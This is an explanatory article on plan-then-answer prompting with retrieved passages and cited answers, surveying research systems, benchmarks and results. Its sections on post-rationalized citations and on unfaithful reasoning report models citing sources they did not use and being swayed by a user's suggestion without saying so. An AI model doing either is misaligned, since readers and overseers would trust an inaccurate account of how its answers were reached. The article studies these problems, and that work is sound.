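# Plan-then-answer prompting with retrieved passages and citations

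## What a planned, cited answer looks like

Plan-then-answer prompting with retrieved passages and citations has a large language model answer a factual question in stages. The model first writes a plan of what it has to look up. A search step then gives it short passages from documents. The model picks out the sentences relevant to the question, then writes an answer in which each statement has a marker pointing to its evidence. This takes longer than answering directly, but it lets a reader or a checking program trace each statement to a particular piece of text.

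*Plan×RAG* (Verma, Midigeshi and colleagues, 2024) introduces its planning method with a question that can be shortened to "When was the coach who led the 2007 South Carolina Gamecocks football team born?" The correct answer is 1945, but the paper shows an earlier system, Self-RAG, answering 1960. A planned, cited answer could look like the one below. Its three passages were written for illustration, but the facts in them are real.

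> **Question.** When was the coach of the 2007 South Carolina Gamecocks football team born?
>
> **Plan.**
>
> Step 1: Who coached the 2007 South Carolina Gamecocks football team?
>
> Step 2: When was that person born?
>
> **Passages.**
>
> P1: Steve Spurrier was head coach of the 2007 South Carolina Gamecocks, in his third season at the university. The team won six games and lost six.
>
> P2: Steve Spurrier was born on April 20, 1945, in Miami Beach, Florida. He won the Heisman Trophy as a college quarterback in 1966 and later had a long coaching career.
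>
> P3: Mark Richt was born on February 18, 1960, in Omaha, Nebraska. He coached Georgia, a conference rival of South Carolina, from 2001 to 2015.
>
> **Supporting facts.**
>
> F1, from P1: Steve Spurrier was head coach of the 2007 South Carolina Gamecocks.
>
> F2, from P2: Steve Spurrier was born on April 20, 1945.
>
> **Answer.** Steve Spurrier coached the 2007 South Carolina Gamecocks (P1). He was born in 1945 (P2).

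P3 is irrelevant, as many search results are. It gives the birth date of Richt, a football coach from the right period and conference. A model that skipped step 1 could choose Richt instead of Spurrier and answer 1960, the same wrong year Self-RAG gave. There is no evidence that Self-RAG made this particular mistake, and one example chosen to introduce a method can't show how often either system fails. But the citations make such a mistake easy to find, because an answer of 1960 would cite P3, and a reader who checked P3 would see that it is about Richt.

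### Prompt, passage and memory

A prompt is the text a model receives before it starts to write. Here it contains the instructions (plan first, then pick out facts, then answer with markers), the question and, once the search has run, the passages. The text the model has already written stays in its input, so the plan and supporting facts can influence the answer. Prompting doesn't change the model itself, but some developers also train a model to produce the format.

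Retrieval is the search step. A program takes a query, which may be the whole question or one step of the plan, and returns the passages that match it best. A passage is a piece of text, often about a paragraph long. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the combination of searching and writing its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation or RAG. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. Their search component turned the question and every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then multiplied the question's list by each passage's list entry by entry, added up the results to get the inner product, and ranked the passages from highest to lowest. During training, the model received the top five or ten passages for each question. Other systems send the query to a web search engine and take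 passages from the pages it returns.

A model can answer from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, as well as from the retrieved passages. The parameters already hold a good deal of factual knowledge, which Lewis and colleagues called parametric memory to distinguish it from the text that a search brings in. Given only the words "The Sun", their text generator completed the title of Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises* without any search. On a standard set of factual questions, their full system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer, though some of those passages may have held useful clues. The generator had 400 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A current model may well have Spurrier's birth year in its parametric memory, and it could then write "1945" without using P2.

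The Gamecocks question needs two facts in sequence, because the person has to be identified before anyone can look up his birth date. Researchers call this a multi-hop question. The original question comes from *HOTPOTQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of such questions built from Wikipedia. *HOTPOTQA* gives the example of asking when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. To answer, one has to identify him as Thom Yorke and then find his birthday. The paper calls Yorke the bridge entity. In the Gamecocks question, the bridge entity is Spurrier.

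Questions of this kind are the usual test case because single-fact questions need no plan and only one citation. Yang and colleagues complained that a system could answer most questions in older datasets by matching the question against a sentence or two in one place. Two-hop questions also make the search harder. A query made of the question's own words should find P1, which contains both "2007" and "Gamecocks", but is less likely to find P2, which contains neither. Step 1 of the plan produces a name, and adding that name to step 2 gives the query needed to find P2. Because the person who wrote the question knows which facts it requires, an examiner can check the steps as well as the final year.

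Yang and colleagues sorted 100 of their questions by hand and found that 42% had this chained form. Others asked for a comparison, such as which of two people is older. The questions are artificial, because paid workers wrote them while looking at pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Few people asking for Steve Spurrier's birthday would naturally identify him by the team he coached in 2007. A good score on such questions is decent evidence that a system can chain facts together, but weaker evidence about how it handles the open-ended requests that people actually type.

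### What the markers are for

A reader who receives only "1945" can either believe it or repeat the research by finding out who coached the team and when he was born. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, describe the same choice between verifying a claim oneself and having to "blindly accept" it. With citation markers, the reader can check the answer by comparing two short sentences with two short passages. Developers wanted citations for their own work as much as for the public. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained a model on people's judgments of which of two answers was better, and made it collect references because each judge would otherwise have faced "a difficult and subjective process of independent research".

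How much the markers are worth depends on two things. Does the cited fact support the answer? And did the model use it?

A reader can check whether a passage supports a statement by comparing the two. "He was born in 1945 (P2)" passes this check. The same sentence citing P1 fails because P1 contains no birth date, even though it supplied the name needed for the second search. Citing P3 fails more plainly. A statement that passes can still be false. If P2 misprinted the year as 1954, an answer of 1954 would be fully supported but wrong. Menick and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested their system on questions designed to invite common misconceptions and found that it could find evidence on the web for false claims.

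A reader cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model used the passage it cites. If the birth year is already in the model's parametric memory, the model may write "1945" from there and then cite P2 because the same year appears in it. The answer would be identical to one that took the year from P2. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization and illustrates it with a question about the capital of Germany. One document states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that already has the answer in memory may cite the first document merely because it agrees, or the second merely because it contains the word "Berlin". A reader can catch the nightlife citation but not the other, because the first document does support the answer.

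If the year is right and P2 confirms it, whether the model actually used P2 hardly matters for Steve Spurrier's birthday. Wallat and colleagues have harder cases in mind, such as legal research and medical questions, where the documents are difficult and simply comparing a statement with its source may not be enough. In those cases, a reader's trust rests partly on the impression that the model worked from the sources it cites, and if it did not, that trust is misplaced. Readers who check every source have little need of that impression, but others still rely on it.

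Menick and colleagues conceded the gap between support and use in 2022, when they wrote that their training pushed the answer and the quotation to agree but did not guarantee that the quotation was the reason for the answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, start from the same problem, a correct answer that cites a source the model did not use. Checking whether the model used a source takes some kind of intervention, such as changing the year in P2 and running the model again to see whether the answer changes.

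### From marked evidence to deep research

The parts of the format appeared separately. A 2018 dataset by Yang and colleagues contains about 113,000 questions, and people marked the sentences that each answer depends on. Retrieval-augmented generation followed in 2020. OpenAI and DeepMind then trained models to quote their sources. OpenAI's WebGPT, from December 2021, browsed the web and collected extracts as it went. DeepMind's GopherCite, by Menick and colleagues in March 2022, set a word-for-word quotation beside each claim.

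Commercial search engines took up the idea soon afterwards. In *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations*, Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues (2024) named BingChat and perplexity.ai as services that print citations inside their answers. They also combined planning with citation by training models to write a list of questions and then a cited summary. Research was growing quickly, from 28 papers on generating text with evidence in 2023 to 96 in 2024, according to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025). Of the 134 papers they reviewed, 62% placed the citation directly after the claim, as the Gamecocks answer does.

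The most elaborate descendants of this method are deep research systems. *SurveyWeave* (2026) describes them as agents (models that choose their own next actions) that repeatedly plan searches, read sources and write a report based on what they find. Google released one in 2024, and OpenAI and Perplexity followed in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), its system worked for 5 to 30 minutes on a request, could draw on hundreds of online sources, and could cite specific sentences or passages from them. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues, who build such agents themselves, make the large claim that they are a "new dominant interface between users and information". They report that in training, a single attempt at a question often takes hundreds of searches.

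At that scale, several agents can share the work instead of one model working through a single list. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Liu, 2026) describes a system in which several planning agents explore outside sources and refine a research plan. Other agents then investigate and draft their assigned sections in parallel, gathering more evidence as they go, and the assembled report is then reviewed to identify which parts need revision. The Gamecocks question needed only a two-line plan, but the plan in this system is a document called the ResearchSpec, which the agents write only after they have started reading.

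## Plans and sub-questions

The plan for a cited answer can be a search plan or a content plan. A search plan is a list of sub-questions that the search step uses as queries. A content plan is an ordered outline of the answer's points, which the model writes once it has the passages. For the question about the Gamecocks coach, the two plans could look like this, where #1 stands for the answer to step 1.

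> **Search plan.**
>
> Step 1: Who coached the 2007 South Carolina Gamecocks football team?
>
> Step 2: When was #1 born?
>
> **Content plan.**
>
> Sentence 1: In what year was Steve Spurrier born?
>
> Sentence 2: Which team did Spurrier coach in 2007?

The content plan reverses the order of the search plan, since someone who asked for a year probably wants to read the year first. It can also use Spurrier's name, which the search has already found. A two-sentence answer hardly needs an outline, but a summary of ten passages might.

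A search plan affects which passages the model reads, so if it works, more answers should be right. A content plan is written after retrieval, so it can't change the passages, but it can make the answer more relevant or its citations more accurate.

### Placeholders and graphs

The #1 in step 2 is a placeholder, which a program replaces with "Steve Spurrier" before it sends the second query. Verma and colleagues, whose Plan×RAG supplied the Gamecocks question, number their sub-questions so that each placeholder refers to one earlier answer. Their full question adds that 2007 was the coach's third season in charge, and their plan for it has four parts, slightly reworded here:

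> 1.1: Who coached the 2007 Gamecocks?
>
> 2.1: In what year did A1.1 become head coach at South Carolina?
>
> 2.2: Was 2007 the third season of A1.1 in that job?
>
> 3.1: In what year was A1.1 born, and is A2.2 consistent with A2.1?

A1.1 is the answer to sub-question 1.1. The first digit gives the layer of the plan and the second gives the position in that layer. Sub-questions 2.1 and 2.2 both need the coach's name but not each other's answers, so the program can run them at the same time. Sub-question 3.1 asks for two pieces of information, although Verma and colleagues want every sub-question to ask for only one, and the birth year doesn't depend on 2.1 or 2.2.

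A plan of this kind is a directed acyclic graph. Each sub-question is a point, an arrow runs from it to every sub-question that uses its answer, and no path of arrows leads back to where it began. Verma and colleagues write the answer to a sub-question q as

G(q) = f(G(Pa(q)), q, D_q)

Here Pa(q) stands for the parents of q (the sub-questions with arrows into it), D_q for the passages retrieved for q, and f for the language model. The model's input is the parents' answers, the sub-question and the passages, with nothing from unrelated parts of the plan. In another of the paper's examples, the question is how far apart the venues of the last two men's cricket World Cup finals are. The plan is to find each venue, then each venue's coordinates, then the distance. These five sub-questions take only three rounds, because the sub-questions about one venue don't depend on those about the other.

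The graph also makes the evidence easier to follow. By default, Plan×RAG retrieves ten passages for a sub-question and keeps the most relevant one, so every intermediate answer has at most one source passage. Verma and colleagues call this attribution by design. When they let the system keep more passages, it still kept only one for 88.5% of 3,978 sub-questions. The design doesn't guarantee that the passage contains the answer, however. They checked correctly answered questions from PopQA, a set of single-fact questions, and found the answer's words in the retrieved passage 76% of the time. In another 12% of cases, the system had retrieved nothing and answered from parametric memory, and in the last 12%, the passage didn't contain the answer's words.

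On *HOTPOTQA*, Plan×RAG's output contained the correct answer for 35.7% of questions, compared with 25.5% for ordinary retrieval with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 33.9% for the larger version of Self-RAG, a system trained to decide when to search. On PopQA, whose questions don't need to be broken down, Plan×RAG got 36.1% and ordinary retrieval 36.5%. These results would fit with planning helping on chained questions. But GPT-4o, a much stronger model, wrote the plans, and Plan×RAG also added a step that selects the best passage. When Verma and colleagues switched off that step, accuracy on 1,500 *HOTPOTQA* questions fell from 39.3% to 31.6%, so a good part of the advantage may come from giving a small model less irrelevant text.

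The planner also made some plans more complex than necessary. It gave about 22% of the PopQA questions a plan with more than one layer, although each question asks for a single fact.

### When the first step goes wrong

When a placeholder in one step is filled with the answer to an earlier step, any mistake in that answer carries over. Suppose the original question asks for the birth date of the person who coached the South Carolina Gamecocks in 2007, but the model writes step 1 as "Who coaches the South Carolina Gamecocks?" The search finds the present coach, the program puts that name into step 2, and the second search returns the present coach's birth date. The passages are genuine, and every sentence of the answer agrees with the passage it cites. A reader can catch the error only by comparing the sub-question with the original question and noticing the missing year, which is a good reason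 for a system to show its plan as well as its citations.

The more steps a question takes, the more chances a model has to make a mistake. If a model got each step right nine times in ten, and the steps were independent, it would get through two steps 81% of the time and four steps 66% of the time. Real systems do much worse. In *D²PLAN*, Luo, Wu and Feng (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan its searches. On MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions take two to four steps, the model answered 44.4% of two-step questions correctly, 25.4% of three-step questions and 13.8% of four-step questions. A success rate of two in three at each step would match the two-step result, but it would predict about 30% for three steps and 20% for four, both higher than the actual results. Each step may be harder in the longer questions, or the extra text that accumulates may interfere with the model's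 answers.

One remedy is to check each answer before the next step uses it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this with PAR-RAG (plan, act and review), described in *Credible Plan-Driven RAG Method for Multi-Hop Question Answering*. The model first writes the whole plan. For each step, it retrieves passages and drafts an answer that cites some of them. It then searches again using the draft answer as the query, because "Steve Spurrier" is a more specific query than "the coach of the 2007 Gamecocks". This second search also draws on a knowledge graph, a network of the people, places and things named in the documents and the relations between them. The model reviews its draft against the new material, corrects it if necessary, and rewrites the next sub-question to include the result. It writes the final answer from the original question and a record of each step's sub-question, answer and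 cited sources.

Zhang and colleagues tested 500 questions from each of three datasets and counted answers that exactly matched the reference. PAR-RAG scored 75% on HotpotQA, 73% on 2WikiMultiHopQA (also built from Wikipedia) and 40% on MuSiQue. The best competitor, which alternates between reasoning and searching without an overall plan, scored 57%, 63% and 29%. These are large gains, but PAR-RAG used about 10,100 tokens (word pieces) per question, compared with 2,000, and took 27 seconds instead of 5. Zhang and colleagues didn't give the competitor the same amount of computation, which may explain some of the gap. Removing either the plan or the review lowered accuracy on all three datasets. The review seems to matter in its own right, which makes sense if one wrong intermediate answer can make a good plan fail.

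### Keeping to the plan or changing it

A system can also work without a full plan by sending one query, reading the results and then choosing the next query. This lets it adapt to what it finds, whereas a model that plans everything at the start must do so without knowing what the sources contain. But the system may lose track of the question as retrieved text accumulates. Luo and colleagues traced 29% of the failures of existing search models to a bad series of queries, with wrong searches or missing ones. In one of their examples, the model left out a time restriction in the original question, much like dropping 2007 from step 1. Another 63% of the failures came from mistaking irrelevant text for evidence or from not searching again when the results were useless. Better planning could help with some of those, but it won't teach a model to tell one person from another, such as Mark Richt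 from Steve Spurrier.

D²Plan divides the work between two models. The Reasoner writes an ordered list of sub-questions with placeholders and decides what to search for. The Purifier reads the five passages that each search returns, judges whether they help with the current sub-question, and passes on the useful part or a short summary. Once the Reasoner has solved a sub-question, it rewrites the next one with the answer filled in. If repeated searches fail, it revises all the remaining sub-questions to take a different approach.

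Luo and colleagues compared this revisable plan with a fixed plan and with no plan. For each condition, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Reasoner first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training favors those that score well. The table gives the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct. FRAMES is a set of questions that need facts from several documents.

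| Training | Plan | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | None | 41.4 | 22.4 | 18.5 |
| Worked examples only | Fixed | 46.4 | 23.4 | 21.2 |
| Worked examples only | Revisable | 48.6 | 26.2 | 25.0 |
| With reinforcement learning | None | 50.0 | 28.1 | 21.8 |
| With reinforcement learning | Fixed | 50.4 | 29.4 | 23.3 |
| With reinforcement learning | Revisable | 52.5 | 33.1 | 26.0 |

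After the full training, which included practice at searching, a fixed plan improved scores by only 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points over no plan, while letting the model revise its plan added another 2.2 to 3.8 points. Some of the gain from revision may come from extra searching. On MuSiQue, the model trained only on worked examples made 4.5 searches per question with a revisable plan, 2.7 with a fixed plan and 2.3 with no plan. However, prompting the model to try again is arguably the purpose of a revisable plan.

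For a deep research system, the first plan is more of a guess, because a broad request doesn't specify the facts it depends on. *DecomposeR* (Hussain, Wu and Lu, 2026) lets the planner look at some search results before it settles on a plan. The planner first draws up a graph from the request alone. The system runs all the searches in the graph, and the planner then drops the ones that found nothing useful, adds new ones and picks a few web pages to read in full. The same model, in a second role as the answerer, writes the report from the revised graph.

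The graph plans both the searches and the content. Its search nodes hold queries. Each aggregate node describes a short intermediate report with two to six points to cover, and a final node describes the answer that combines these reports. One search can feed several intermediate reports, which neither a simple list nor a tree can represent.

Hussain and colleagues trained a version that had to keep its first graph. It scored 35.1 on DeepResearchBench, a collection of research tasks written by experts, while the version that could revise scored 41.8. On HealthBench, which consists of health conversations, the scores were 36.7 without revision and 42.0 with it, and on a set of scholarly questions they were 67.5 and 71.4. Replacing the graph with a plain list of searches lowered the DeepResearchBench score further, to 34.2. These scores measure the quality of the report, such as whether it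 covers what a good answer should, and not whether its citations support it. The planner also chooses which pages to read in full during the revision turn, so better evidence may explain part of the gain. Once the answerer begins to write, the plan stays fixed even if a branch turns out to be empty.

### Who writes the plan

A model asked for a plan may not produce a good one. In *APEX-Searcher*, Chen, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding a planning step to two models that had not been trained to plan. Average exact-match accuracy across four multi-hop datasets rose from 27.6% to 30.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model but fell from 13.4% to 12.6% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The larger model gained 11.7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.9 on MuSiQue but lost 1.6 points on each of the other two datasets, one of which was HotpotQA.

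Chen and colleagues then trained the planner by comparing its plans with plans written by people. A program turns every sub-question into a vector and pairs up those with similar meanings, whatever their order or exact wording. The planner's reward is

R = 2M / (number of sub-questions in its plan + number in the human plan)

where M is the number of pairs. If a human plan for the Gamecocks question had two sub-questions, and the model wrote those two plus a needless "Where is South Carolina?", M would be 2 and the reward 4/5. A perfect match earns 1. The formula thus penalizes padding as well as omissions, and plans became shorter during training.

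With the trained planner, the averages rose to 33.8% for the larger model and 18.1% for the smaller. Chen and colleagues separately trained the models to carry out the steps by writing queries, judging whether they had enough evidence and extracting answers. Both kinds of training together brought the averages to 37.6% and 33.5%. For the smaller model, training in the steps without any plan gave 23.5%, far above the 18.1% it reached with the trained planner alone. A plan helps little if the model can't answer its sub-questions, such as "When was Steve Spurrier born?", from a passage.

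Luo and colleagues also rewarded their planner for writing the right number of sub-questions. Without this reward, it tended to write too many. For example, when the question was where Ulrich Walter's employer has its headquarters, it would first write a sub-question about who Ulrich Walter is. Such redundant sub-questions appeared in 25 of 600 plans without the reward and in 5 with it.

These experiments used small models, and a larger one may plan well enough without special training. Hussain and colleagues found some evidence for this when GPT-5, given only a prompt, planned about as well as their own 8-billion-parameter planner did after reinforcement learning. They gave the plans from each planner to the same writer, GPT-4.1, so that any difference in the reports had to come from the plans. Reports written from GPT-5's plans scored 39.5 on DeepResearchBench. Those written from the smaller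 planner's plans scored 35.4 before reinforcement learning and 39.8 after it.

### Questions as a blueprint

Fierro and colleagues tested whether a content plan improves citations. Their plan, called a blueprint, lists the questions the answer will address, grouped by the sentence that answers them. The model receives a query and ten retrieved passages, writes the blueprint, and continues directly to the cited answer. There is no further search, so the blueprint can't correct poor retrieval.

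The method has two versions. In the first, the model makes up the questions itself. In the second, it copies them from a list that another model prepares beforehand by reading each passage and writing five questions that the passage answers. For the Gamecocks, P2 might come with "When was Steve Spurrier born?" and "Which trophy did Spurrier win in 1966?", and P3 with "When was Mark Richt born?" The model would copy the first of these into its plan and leave the other two. Because every copied question belongs to a passage, the plan already shows where the evidence is. The disadvantage is that the other model has to write questions for every passage, including those that the answer won't use.

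No dataset included such plans, so Fierro and colleagues generated them automatically. They started from AQuAMuSe, which pairs real search queries with web passages and Wikipedia summaries of about 107 words. For the first version of the plans, a model generated ten questions for each sentence of a summary and ten for the whole summary. For each sentence, the program kept the question that shared the most words with it. For the second version, the program selected from the passages' own questions and discarded any that the summary didn't answer. An entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, added citations by finding the passage most likely to support each sentence. The researchers then trained the 3-billion-parameter LongT5 model on 6,599 of these examples and tested it on 849 others.

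To score the citations, they used the same entailment model to check whether each cited sentence followed from the passages it cited. Without a plan, 72.6% of cited sentences passed, compared with 74.2% with made-up questions and 74.4% with copied questions, a gain of less than two percentage points in both cases.

Human judges saw a larger difference, at least for copied questions. In a random sample of 50 test examples, they rated 46.9% of sentences as fully supported when the model had no plan, 49.4% when it made up its questions and 58.3% when it copied them. Copied questions did better than both alternatives by a statistically significant margin. The judges were also much stricter than the entailment model, which is one reason to be careful with automatic support scores. If the human figures are closer to the truth, copying questions from the passages improves citations a good deal,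 but having the model make up its own questions helps little.

Answers written from a blueprint still needed citation markers. When Fierro and colleagues moved the citations from the answer to the questions in the plan, the share of supported sentences fell from 74.2% to 61.5%. The share was 63.8% when they left the markers out and used the source of each copied question as the citation, although this had seemed to be the main convenience of copying questions.

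They also tested the version with made-up questions on new datasets, comparing it with ChatGPT prompted to cite sources. Judges found 88.1% of its sentences fully supported, compared with 76.5% for ChatGPT, but its answers were less often correct. It had also been trained on thousands of cited examples, while ChatGPT saw only a few in its prompt, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the plan itself.

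The paper is from 2024 and uses a small, older type of model trained separately for this one task. The newer experiments by Luo and colleagues and Chen and colleagues do remove the plan while keeping much else the same, but they score only the final answer, not the citations. Their gains in accuracy don't show that the cited passages support the answers any better, since a model can find the right coach and still cite the wrong passage for his birthday.

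### Answering sub-questions separately

Sub-questions may also make a model's written reasoning a better guide to how it reached its answer. Suppose a user adds to the Gamecocks question, "I think he was born in 1960." A model that works through the whole question in one go has this remark in its context throughout. It may choose 1960 because the user suggested it, then write reasoning that supports that year without mentioning the suggestion. If a fresh copy of the model receives only "When was Steve Spurrier born?", the remark can't affect its reply.

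*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of reasoning. In chain of thought, the model writes free-form steps before it answers. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes sub-questions and their answers in a single context, with all earlier text available at each step. In factored decomposition, the model answers each sub-question in a separate context, then uses the collected sub-questions and answers to answer the original question.

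The researchers tested one Anthropic model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets, including yes-or-no questions from *HOTPOTQA*. The model had no retrieved passages and answered from parametric memory. Nobody can observe the model's true reasoning directly, so the researchers altered its written reasoning or the question and checked whether the answer changed.

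In one test, researchers put a mistake into a reasoning step and had the model continue from there. If the answer stayed the same, the model may not have been relying on that step. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer, and the model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning. Any resulting loss of accuracy points to an influence missing from that reasoning.

| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
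|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The results for the wrong suggestion fit the argument about separate contexts well. With sub-questions in a shared context, the model lost more accuracy than with ordinary chain of thought. Separate contexts cut the loss by more than half but didn't remove it, perhaps because the model still sees the user's suggestion when it breaks up the question and when it gives the final answer.

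The test with inserted mistakes is harder to interpret, because a model that keeps its answer may have either ignored the faulty step or noticed it and corrected it later. Radhakrishnan and colleagues therefore also cut the reasoning short at various points and asked for an answer. With chain of thought, the model often reached its usual answer after reading only a small part of the reasoning, and sub-questions in a shared context made little difference. When each sub-question had a separate context, the model needed much more of the reasoning. A further test, in which the right choice in every worked example was "A", didn't clearly distinguish the three methods.

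Factored decomposition was 4.2 percentage points less accurate than chain of thought, though it still did better than answering from worked examples without any reasoning, at 79.7%. Some of the loss came from sub-questions that made no sense alone, such as "When was he born?", which a model can't answer without seeing the previous step. The experiment is from 2023 and covers a single model, so neither the size of the benefit nor the loss of accuracy necessarily carries over to current models.

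Plan×RAG has a similar separation, because each sub-question comes with only the answers to its parent questions and its own passages. That should keep a user's guess about 1960 out of the search for Spurrier's birthday, as long as the planner doesn't copy the guess into the sub-question.

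## Supporting facts chosen before the answer is written

Searches return more text than the answer needs. In the Gamecocks example, P2 has two sentences, and only the first gives Steve Spurrier's birth date. The format therefore has the model pick out the sentences it needs before it writes the answer, so a reader can check a sentence instead of a whole passage. Developers also hope that the model will stick to the evidence it has just written down, but that is harder to show.

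### Marking and scoring the facts

For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues defined supporting facts as the sentences that determine the answer and asked the workers who wrote the questions to mark them. One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple." The answer is Malfunkshun, and the worker marked five sentences in two paragraphs. Four connect the album to the singer Andrew Wood, and Wood to Malfunkshun. The fifth only describes Mother Love Bone as a rock band from Seattle, and another worker might well have left it out.

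A system can get the answer right and the evidence wrong, or the reverse, so Yang and colleagues score the two together. For the facts, precision (P) is the share of the system's chosen sentences that belong to the marked set. Recall (R) is the share of the marked set that the system found. For the answer, precision and recall count words instead of sentences. The joint score multiplies each measure across answer and evidence, then combines the results:

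P_joint = P_answer × P_facts

R_joint = R_answer × R_facts

Joint F1 = 2 × P_joint × R_joint / (P_joint + R_joint)

F1 is the usual name for this kind of average and has nothing to do with the fact labeled F1 in the Gamecocks example.

Suppose a system correctly answers 1945 and names three facts, the two required ones and Mark Richt's birth date. The answer has a precision and recall of 1. The facts have a recall of 1 but a precision of 2/3, because one of the three isn't required. Joint precision is 2/3, joint recall is 1, and joint F1 is 0.8. A system that named exactly the right facts but answered 1960 would have a joint F1 of 0.

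People disagree about what counts as evidence, so a perfect score is unrealistic. Yang and colleagues had at least three more workers redo each of 1,000 questions, then compared the original worker's response with the closest new one. The answer and the full set of facts both matched exactly on only 52.3% of the questions, and the joint F1 was 82.6 out of 100. The researchers' own system reached a joint F1 of 41.4 on the test questions when given ten paragraphs, two of them relevant.

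Picking out the right sentences could help a system both answer and explain its answers. The system's answers had an F1 of 58.3 when it was given all ten paragraphs, 63.6 when given only the two relevant ones, and 67.0 when given only the marked sentences. But reaching 67.0 would require perfect sentence selection. Training the system to mark the sentences itself accounted for only about two points of the 58.3.

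### Facts and answer in one sequence

The 2018 system marked facts with a classifier, a component that judged each sentence. A language model can write its choices out as text instead. Yavuz, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Multi-hop Question Answering as Single Sequence Prediction*, built on an earlier method called fusion-in-decoder. It encodes each passage separately along with the question, joins the results and writes an answer from them. Their version, Path-FiD, numbers the sentences in each passage. The model writes the title of the first passage, the numbers of the sentences it needs from there, the same for the second passage, and finally the answer. For the Gamecocks question, its output would amount to this:

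> 2007 South Carolina Gamecocks football team, sentence 1. Steve Spurrier, sentence 1. Answer: 1945.

On HotpotQA, Path-FiD raised the share of answers that exactly matched the reference from 64.4% to 65.8%. An extended version reached 72.7%. Both versions write down their supporting facts, but the extended one also encodes passages in pairs, which lets the model relate them to each other while it reads, and most of the further gain seems to come from that. Path-FiD named exactly the sentences marked as supporting facts for 59.3% of questions.

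Ramesh, Sreedhar and Hu (2023), in *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA*, noticed that Path-FiD sometimes went to the wrong passage. Their system, SeqGraph, adds links between passages. If P1 mentions Steve Spurrier and P2 is about him, SeqGraph uses Wikipedia's hyperlinks to connect the mention to the title of P2. A small neural network passes information along the links while the main model encodes the text. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers that Ramesh and colleagues measured for the larger model of each type.

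| System | What it writes | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-decoder | Answer only | 65.6 | 36.0 |
| Path-FiD | Evidence, then answer | 65.3 | 42.3 |
| SeqGraph | Evidence, then answer, with linked passages | 66.5 | 46.0 |

In this comparison, writing the evidence first didn't help on HotpotQA, so the gain that Yavuz and colleagues found there may not be robust. It helped a good deal on MuSiQue, and the links added almost four points more. But because MuSiQue doesn't mark individual sentences, the models instead wrote passage titles and the answer to each intermediate step. For example, they wrote "Steve Spurrier" before looking for his birthday. Some of the gain may come from solving the question in steps rather than from naming the evidence.

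### Evidence inside the reasoning

Current models often reason at length before they answer. *REFACT* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to copy evidence into this reasoning at the point where it needs it. Each copied piece can be anything from a name to part of a paragraph, and is enclosed in numbered tags. In one example, the question is which body of water is near the birthplace of the footballer George Mills. The model copies a statement that Mills was born in Deptford, then one that Deptford lies on the south bank of the Thames, and answers "River Thames." Without the special training, the model found both facts but kept looking and settled on Deptford Creek. The question is vague enough to make that a plausible answer, but the dataset accepts only the Thames.

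To train the model, Jin and colleagues first had a stronger one, a preview version of Gemini 3.1, write examples of tagged reasoning for questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. They hid the relevant passages inside long, unrelated novels and journal articles, then trained two small Qwen3 models to produce the same reasoning from this longer input. Reinforcement learning followed, with four rewards. The model earned credit if

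- its tags had the correct form,
- its answer was right,
- the copied text came from the marked supporting facts, and
- another model, GPT-4o, could answer the question from the copied text alone.

The last reward is meant to catch evidence that is genuine but insufficient. For the Gamecocks question, Spurrier's birth date alone shouldn't pass, because it doesn't connect him to the team. However, GPT-4o might supply that connection from parametric memory, and the insufficient evidence would then pass.

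Averaged over five sets of questions about long documents, answer F1 rose from 53.0 to 55.3 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 56.0 to 58.4 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Reasoning length fell from 969 to 401 tokens for the smaller model and from 1,177 to 677 for the larger one. The larger model copied 7 facts per question instead of 22, and the F1 of its evidence, measured against the supporting facts, rose from 41.2 to 51.0.

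The two rewards for evidence improved answer accuracy only a little. With rewards for form and correct answers alone, the models scored 54.8 and 57.5. Adding the reward for copying from the right facts lowered both scores slightly, and adding the check for sufficient evidence then raised them to their final levels.

### Selecting spans, planning sentences, writing

A paragraph-long answer can draw on a dozen facts, and the reader has to know which ones support each sentence. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch et al., 2024) divides the work into three steps.

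1. The model copies out spans from the documents that bear on the question. A span is a stretch of text that can be shorter than a sentence. A program looks for each span in the documents and discards any it can't find.
2. The model sorts the spans into groups, one for each sentence of the answer, and puts the groups in order. The result is a content plan made of evidence, whereas the blueprints of Fierro and colleagues consist of questions.
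3. The model writes one sentence from each group, with the earlier sentences in view so that the text reads smoothly.

In the third step, the model looks for the sentence s_(i+1) that maximizes

p(s_(i+1) | s_1, …, s_i, C_(i+1))

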